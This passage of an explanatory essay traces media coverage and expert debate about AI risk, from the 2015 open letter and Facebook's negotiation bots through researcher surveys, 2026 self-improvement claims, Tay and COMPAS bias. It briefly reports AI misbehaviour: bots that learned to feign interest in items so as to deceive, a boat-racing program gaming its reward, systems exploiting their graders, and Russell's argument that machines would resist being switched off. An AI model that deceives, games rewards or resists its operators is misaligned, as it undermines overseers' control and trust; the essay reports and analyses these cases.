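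Sofge did make the calls. Bart Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told him that the popular press always chose the "really extreme angle" of superintelligence, which was "not that big of a worry for us". The coverage alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, who said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Sofge concluded that the institute regarded runaway AI as a question to study, not a threat, and that the researchers who feared it were an extreme minority.

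Musk pledged his $10 million the same day. In an update to the article, Sofge admitted that he had either "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence immediately or underestimated how panicked Musk was. Musk had said in a video that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover.

The update undermines half of Sofge's case. Reporters misdescribed the letter by attributing a few signers' fear of a catastrophe to all of them, but they were right that some of the people behind it had that fear. They could have found evidence for this in the research document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. Near its end, the document quotes a Stanford study that lists, as a subject for research, the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that would threaten humanity.

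The letter made that mistake easy because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* complained that people like Hawking and Musk urged caution without making clear what to be cautious of. A reporter who asked several signers about this would have received different answers.

The publicity both suited and hurt the organisers. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists Popular Science, the BBC and CNET as "sample media coverage", without comment. But the research document ends by "vigorously" contesting people's description of its agenda as "anti-AI".

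### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. The reports were based on a real experiment, in which Facebook's researchers built bots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each bot had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

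In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 bargaining conversations between people. These bots wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had them practise against each other and rewarded them for scoring points. In some early trials both bots learned at the same time, and nothing in the reward favoured proper English, so their messages drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that repeating a word could be a way of counting, so saying it five times might mean five copies of an item.

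The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it changed the training. One bot stayed fixed and kept writing like a person while the other learned, and the learner also practised regularly on human sentences. Most people who later bargained with the bots did not realise they were talking to a program. The paper explains in a single sentence why the team kept one bot fixed, and that sentence mentions "divergence from human language".

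Facebook itself supplied the more exciting phrase, writing in its blog post of 14 June that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating". The first reactions were cheerful. The Atlantic presented the news as a glimpse of the future of language, and the Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) described the idea as having great potential for poetry. On 14 July the website Co.Design asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. It reported that Facebook's researchers had noticed the new language and then, in words quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, "they stopped it". Co.Design also gave the mundane reason for stopping it, but many later reports left that out.

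Musk warned the American governors about AI the next day, and his public quarrel with Zuckerberg followed about ten days later. The chatbot story was now associated with a famous name. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how it spread. Inquisitr ran a version on 29 July that compared the bots to Skynet, Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Along the way, reports began to date the experiment to the days after the quarrel, although Facebook had published it almost six weeks before the quarrel. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* gave this false order of events and said that the company had acted because "things got out of hand".

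By 1 August the story was in several British newspapers. The Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", which Kahn (2026) quoted in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). Another site's headline claimed that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, which McKay (2017) set out to rebut in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*.

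Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team had stopped and adjusted some experiments. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post that Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots 'invent own language'* (2017) reprinted. He wrote that, by the newspapers' standard, researchers shut down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine".

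The BBC assigned reporter Chris Baraniuk to check the story, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). The BBC's article, which a Ghanaian radio station republished as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (Citi 97.3 FM, 2017), also used the words "shut down", but explained that the bots were doing something the team did not want to study. It was therefore partly true that the bots were stopped, but the newspapers made up the fear in the story or copied it from others who had.

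The bots also did something closer to what Bostrom worried about, and none of these headlines mentioned it. Some of them learned to pretend that they wanted a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals. The deception was very small, over hats and balls, but the bots had found a method that their makers had not planned.

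Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that the bots were no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles, or your shoes". He blamed large corporate laboratories as well as journalists, because he thought the laboratories promoted their results far too aggressively, in articles that looked like journalism but were not objective. Facebook's post supports his criticism, since the company claimed in it that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say".

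Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, found that people were still sharing the story four years later despite the corrections, often with pictures of scary robots. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew similar headlines in early 2026 after some agents posted about wanting private channels that people could not read. Kahn reported that two of the three most viral screenshots led back to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Batra pointed out that the agents' training data no doubt included the coverage of the Facebook experiment, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Kahn still thought that agents which learned mainly by trial and error might well develop codes that people would struggle to follow.

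### False, or only dramatic?

Hawking did warn about the end of the human race, so a headline saying that AI could end mankind did not exaggerate his warning. The Future of Life Institute did not object to such language either. It complains about robots with red shiny eyes, but on the same page it recommends articles entitled "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all" and "Stephen Hawking Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence Wiping Out Humanity". The speakers supplied some of the drama themselves. Musk, for example, spoke of a demon and of robots killing people in the street.

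The headlines about a pledge and a deal were false, and so were the reports of panic at Facebook. The robots misled readers less obviously, by changing the reason for the warning. Hawking feared a very capable machine with the wrong goal, but the robots led readers to imagine one that hates people. The BBC's quotations from December had left out what the machine would be trying to do, so readers had little to go on except the films.

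Hawking tried to correct this in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. Tegmark (2015) collected the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One question came from a teacher of AI who kept having what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his classes. He would tell them that software ruthlessly pursues a goal that people wrote for it, without motives or malice. Students who had read about Hawking and Musk would argue with him.

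"You're right: media often misrepresent what is actually said," Hawking replied. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared people to ants whose anthill is in an area that someone wants to flood for a hydroelectric project. The builder would drown the ants without hating them. Hawking did not withdraw his warning, and said elsewhere in the session that an intelligence explosion might produce machines that surpass people in intelligence by more than people surpass snails.

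The Independent reported Hawking's answers under a headline saying that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". The article quoted his remarks about malice and the ants, and correctly explained that machines might kill people by accident, but it left out his complaint about the media. Its passage on unemployment began, "Before the robots become so powerful that they accidentally kill us", although Hawking's answer on that subject had been about machines and who owns them.

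The teacher had assumed that he and Hawking disagreed, and had asked whether their views could be reconciled. The two may have differed over how great the danger was, but they agreed that it did not depend on an evil machine. The teacher's students had learned from the press that Hawking thought it did.

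## Did AI researchers share the alarm?

Four days after Hawking's BBC interview, Ingham and Mollard (2014) reported for the news agency AFP, in *Artificial intelligence*, that a group of academics was divided over his warning. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence that technology would begin to develop separately from people. Tony Cohn, who works on automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime, because machines lacked the common sense to cope with ordinary noise and clutter. Bostrom agreed that the danger was not immediate, but still expected machines to overtake people eventually and bring existential risks when they did.

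Most sceptics in the field said that superintelligence was far off and that nobody could usefully prepare for it yet, though few said it was impossible. A minority attacked Good's argument itself, and their objections are the ones that the events of 2026 can test.

### The objections

Bart Selman made the most technical objection. He told Popular Science in January 2015 that newcomers to AI confused what a computer can do in principle with what it can do in practice, and assumed that enough extra resources would set off an explosion in ability. But the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially with their size. Suppose a program must find the best setting for 50 on-off switches by trying every combination. There are 2^50 combinations, about a million billion, and each extra switch doubles the number. A machine that made itself a million times faster could handle only 70 switches in the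 same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

Selman expected computers to match people in particular skills, such as recognising speech, within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that they would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians", and thought the barriers might be fundamental. If Selman was right, Good's argument fails at an early step, because a machine that can't program well can't design a better machine. He thought "a few people" should study whether an intelligence explosion was possible even in principle.

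The exponential argument is flawed because it applies to people too. Mathematicians don't try every possible proof, and Selman himself had helped devise programs that solve many very large puzzles by guessing well. A superintelligence would only have to guess better than people do. The board game Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. When DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo in January 2016, leading researchers thought a machine was about ten years from mastering the game. According to Metz, LeCun had said two weeks earlier that such a machine was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo had learned which moves looked promising and ignored nearly all the others.

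Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted objection. In March 2015 he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day overcrowd Mars, but nobody had landed there yet, so working on the problem would achieve nothing. Ng accepted that the danger might arise, but he assumed that it was distant and that people would have time to deal with it once they could see what it looked like. By "turning evil" he also meant the kind of danger shown in films, which Bostrom and Russell did not fear either.

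In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people misjudged machines because they judged them as they would judge each other. When a machine performed a narrow task well, they assumed it had the general competence a person would need to do the same. His example was a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who can do that also knows roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, and that nobody eats one, but the program has none of this knowledge.

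Brooks also warned against assuming that past growth will continue. The memory of Apple's iPod music player grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had doubled every year after that, a player of the same price would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone of that year had 256. He also did not think a superintelligence could take anyone by surprise, because many less capable machines would come first and people would adapt to each of them.

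Brooks's debate with the writer Sam Harris at a private conference in March 2018 turned personal. Harris said that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, and he implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. That was a reasonable complaint about a prediction with no date, but in 2018 nobody could check Brooks's own claim either. He had written in 2014 that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years.

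### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written Keras, a popular software library for deep learning, made the fullest attack on Good's argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that every mind is good at particular problems in a particular environment, and denied that intelligence is a quantity that a brain or a program has more or less of. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

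He then pointed out that no human has ever designed anything more intelligent than a human. Most of what people can do comes from language, tools, books and institutions, which billions of people built up over thousands of years. Civilisation as a whole was designing the machines, he argued, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one engineer would not be able to do the same.

Chollet's last argument was about self-improvement. Science already improves itself, since scientists use its products, such as computers and better instruments, to do more science. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet Chollet judged that discoveries of comparable importance have come at a roughly steady pace, because scientists make the easy ones first and the part of their work that improves least slows the rest. If ability grows linearly, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, which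 is the reverse of Solomonoff's calculation. Linear growth corresponds to a value of r well below 1 in the equation that Chan and colleagues use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered within days. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that had worked on the control problem since long before Bostrom's book. He argued that the theorem is irrelevant because it averages over every conceivable world, including worlds with no patterns. The real world has patterns, and a mind that is better at finding them can be better at nearly everything. Humans also outdo chimpanzees at tasks for which human ancestors did not evolve, and chimpanzees brought up among books do not become scientists.

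This seems a good answer to the first two of Chollet's arguments, but a weaker one to the third. How much a slow part of the research delays the fast parts is an empirical question, and in 2017 no AI system could do enough research to answer it.

### Russell's replies

Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, told AFP that the biggest barrier to AI was motivation. Evolution has given people a drive to survive, he said, but such a drive is "very difficult to implement" in a machine. Stuart Russell thought nobody would have to implement it, because survival helps with almost any goal, as Bostrom also argued. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, quoted Russell saying so in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. Russell later gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is dead.

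Russell also had a mathematical reason to expect that the assigned task would be wrong. A designer may write an objective that mentions only some of the variables that determine the state of the world. A system that optimises this objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, because doing so may help a little and nothing in the objective forbids it. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. For example, an objective that tells a car only to reach the airport as fast as possible leaves out variables such as the passenger's comfort and pedestrians' safety.

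OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. According to Metz, the program collected them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. This harmless example supports the part of Russell's argument about wrong objectives. It offers no evidence about whether a machine would resist its operators, because the program could not tell that it had any.

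Russell objected to Ng's comparison with Mars because AI companies were spending billions to reach human-level AI, whereas nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what anyone would breathe. He liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

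The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong even about the very near future, but not how often that happens. Many AI predictions have erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who shared Bostrom's worries, wrote in his book that predictions of AI within 15 to 25 years had "littered the field" since 1956, and that none had come true.

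Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but Muehlhauser thought that work on control would take decades too, much like the effort to manage climate change. His case therefore did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. His dispute with Ng was about how long it would take to build a dangerous machine and how long it would take to learn to control one. Nobody had a good estimate of either. Muehlhauser conceded that the problem might look less daunting after more research, and that the world might solve it, as it had dealt with the chemicals that destroy ozone.

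### Counting heads

At the end of the debate between Brooks and Harris, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". By then there were several sets of figures on how common the worry was among AI scientists, including Etzioni's own.

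For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: two sets of conference participants, the members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 answered. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents thought there was about a one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

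The most-cited researchers were calmer, giving an average probability of 8% to "existential catastrophe" and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. The average for catastrophe was 18% across the whole sample and highest among people who had attended conferences on general AI, a subject that few mainstream researchers took seriously at the time. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, and those who thought the subject silly had the least reason to reply.

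In 2016 Etzioni polled the fellows of the AAAI, who are senior researchers honoured by the association, and 80 of the 193 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought humans would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

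The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, under the headline *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but had drawn a conclusion about risk. The objection is right, because someone who accepted the date of 2050 from Bostrom's book and was terrified would still have ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni did establish that a quarter of these senior researchers thought superintelligence would never come, and that hardly any expected it soon.

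*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 answered. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad" (the survey's example was human extinction), and a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them.

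The respondents also read Russell's argument about badly chosen goals. About 70% thought it described a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% agreed with Ng that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

### How firm are the percentages?

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 and October 2023, with questions that AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes as nearly identical. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate. Their estimate for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116. The two events are almost the same, and the 69-year gap between the estimates came mostly from the wording of the questions.

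Wording affected the answers on extinction as well. Different respondents saw one of three versions of the question.

| What might happen | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same | 10% | 19.4% |

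Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so the third probability can't really be higher than the first. The researchers were estimating by intuition rather than from a model, and a question that named a cause made extinction feel more likely. The gap between median and mean also shows that a minority gave very high figures.

The answers depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the first question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times that of the AI researchers. The paper attributes much of the difference to the kind of person who attends such an event.

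Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he objected to how it framed the subject, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A group at University College London made the same criticism and ran its own survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their top concern (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

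The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. More than half of the respondents in 2023 said that AI's effect on misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

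The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe was not "fringe" among researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 sample gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Etzioni was more accurate about priorities, since few researchers treated the danger as the most urgent issue in their field.

Opinion about how fast AI should develop seems to have moved since then. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported that in 2023 about 35% of respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly and about 35% wanted it to go faster, with three times as many wanting it "much faster" as "much slower". When the London researchers asked whether AI should develop as fast as possible, four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In early November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems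 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models.

The three questions differ, and part of the rise may come from the narrower question, since a person might want slower work on the most advanced models but faster work on AI for medicine. The rise is still consistent with other evidence. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

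In 2026 a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published the judgments of 272 experts, gathered by the Delphi method, in which participants revise their estimates after seeing the group's. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts thought 5 of 24 kinds of risk were more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The catastrophes included financial harm and authoritarian takeover as well as physical harm, so these are not estimates of the likelihood of extinction. Neil Thompson of MIT said that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat such risks as "intolerable".

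### Programmers and mathematicians

Selman sounded more worried by 2018, when he told Metz that researchers were creating very powerful systems and that "we cannot understand their impact". His 2015 doubts about programmers and mathematicians were specific enough to check.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Klainerman's essay on the release and the fear of extinction, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), cites a *Le Monde* headline in which a researcher says of OpenAI, "They have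 annihilated my field of research".

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That seems clearly to be the creativity Selman had in mind. The theorem also concerns his other argument, because it implies that for many problems like the one with the switches, even finding an answer slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems of that kind. The exponential barriers are probably real, but they didn't prevent a machine from proving this important theorem.

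Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the clearest figures on programming. Infobae reported in October 2026, from Anthropic's filing to sell shares, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

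The first figure is better supported, because a company can count its code and faces penalties for misleading investors, though it also wants to impress them. The second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models of how much of the work Claude led. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because when programs are easy to write, people write them whether or not anyone needs them.

### Has self-improvement begun?

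Self-improvement has begun in the broad sense, which allows for people in charge. AI systems at Anthropic already do a large part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote everything themselves, then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and then agents that write whole files. The last stage would be a system that builds its own successor without people, which the company accepts might increase the risk of losing control. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that self-improvement was an abstract and futuristic idea "until recently", but that AI can now program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently for long periods.

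That list also weakens Brooks's objection. The program with the Frisbee could do only one thing, so it was a mistake to infer that it could do related things. That inference is less of a mistake when the same system can do most of them. Ng's objection has held up worse. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That forecast may be wrong, but it is not about something centuries away.

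None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion, and Chollet's bottleneck helps to explain why. Suppose that AI does a fraction p of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1−p) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast with p at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so most of the acceleration would come as the last human tasks disappear. The calculation is crude, since the share of work that Claude leads is not the share of time it saves, and experiments take computing time whoever designs them. But it shows that the bottleneck protects people only while a substantial part of the research remains slow.

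Whether they will disappear depends partly on how well machines can check their own work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a research review, concludes that systems trained on their own output improve where a computer can verify the answers, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where it can't. Systems that grade themselves learn to exploit the grader, and automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. The impressive results of 2026 therefore come from the fields where self-improvement ought to work best. AI research falls somewhere in between, because a test score is easy to verify, but people may need months to find out whether a new model is honest or whether an idea will still work at a larger scale.

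To show that an intelligence explosion was under way, researchers would have to measure the results of AI research rather than the amount of it, and find that equal gains in ability were arriving at ever shorter intervals because AI was doing the work. Anthropic's figures on code and research do not measure that. Conitzer argues that there are not yet clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improvement is likely to turn out. The AAAI panel asked researchers for something close to such frameworks in 2009.

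## Which other threats took over the headlines after 2016?

Researchers were still arguing about superintelligence, which nobody had built, when reporters began to find faults in systems that courts, police forces and companies were already using. Their stories were about present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do. Some of these systems were so simple that they barely counted as AI, but reporters could often name someone a system had hurt, which nobody could do for a superintelligence.

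### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman on Twitter and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some of them tried to teach it racist and sexist phrases. Many of its worst messages were copied, because Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to, but it generated others itself. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up." Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 messages, and apologised.

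Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, failed in public, so nobody had to investigate it. It insulted people but did little lasting damage. The Telegraph called it a "Hitler-loving sex robot". A similar Microsoft chatbot in China had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Microsoft's main mistake was probably not planning for users who wanted to make Tay misbehave.

### The COMPAS risk score

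In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that courts in several American states used to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the exact calculation secret, but the scores were based on 137 questions, such as whether a parent had ever gone to jail. None of the questions asked about race.

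The article opened with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman, and a friend had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, but dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

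The scores could lengthen a prison sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and his lawyer had accepted a deal for a year in the county jail. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, overturned the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. On appeal the judge cut this to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not seen the scores.

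Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like Borden and Prater, so such pairs alone prove little. ProPublica therefore obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people from Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table's counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and "reoffended" means a new arrest.

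| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, had a higher-risk score | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, had a low-risk score | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on defendants who did not reoffend, among whom black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that such error rates were of "no practical use" to the people who work with the scores, presumably because a judge sees only the score and can't know who will reoffend. A higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel analysed ProPublica's data separately and also found no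 evidence that the score predicted differently by race, according to a summary by Community Resources for Justice.

Both sides had done their sums correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk score, and p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a lower-risk score.

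Suppose Northpointe had designed COMPAS so that, in both groups, 61% of the people it rated higher-risk reoffended and it missed 37% of reoffenders. The last two parts of the equation would then multiply to about 0.40 for each group. But 51% of the black defendants reoffended, which makes p/(1−p) about 1.06, and 39% of the white defendants did, which makes it about 0.65. The false positive rates would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a large gap even though the other two rates were equal. The real gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS missed more of the white reoffenders.

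A court could equalise the error rates by setting a separate cut-off for each race, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, giving them the same average score also conflicts with calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same risk in each group.

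*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right measure depends on the decision. When a court uses a score to detain people, a false positive jails someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter most. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs a score that means the same for all of them. On that view, ProPublica had the better argument about jail. But the 51% and 39% are rates of arrest rather than offences. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still pass on that bias.

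ProPublica also made mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its data incorrectly, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still held. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica also wrote that 45% of the black defendants with higher-risk scores "were misclassified". In fact, of the black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% had higher-risk scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, the table shows that 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were misclassified, so using the wrong denominator reversed the comparison.

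Even so, this story was far easier to report than Hawking's warning. A photographer could visit the two people in it, and the company could respond. Anyone could download the data and repeat the calculation, which is how critics found the error. A reporter who wanted to test Hawking's claim about the end of the human race could only interview someone who disagreed. The story's figures could also be stated in one sentence, although "twice as likely" left out most of what the two sides disputed.

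In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a challenge by Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited his COMPAS score when sentencing him. ProPublica reported that the court let judges keep using the scores but required warnings with them, including one about race. COMPAS stayed in use after the scandal, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, with users in hundreds of jurisdictions.

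### Faces

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that a face-detection program did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In February 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The table gives the share of wrong guesses.

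| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was wrong about 6% of the time overall, but that average hid its failure with one darker-skinned woman in five. The COMPAS equation does not make these errors unavoidable, because it concerns predictions about groups that behave differently. Each portrait had a right answer, and a better program could get nearly all of them right. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a second test in 2019, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5%. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, got 31% of them wrong.

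*Gender Shades* tested how well programs guess someone's sex from their face, but people often cite it as if it had tested how well they recognise who someone is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested recognition in December 2019 and found that many programs confused two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white.

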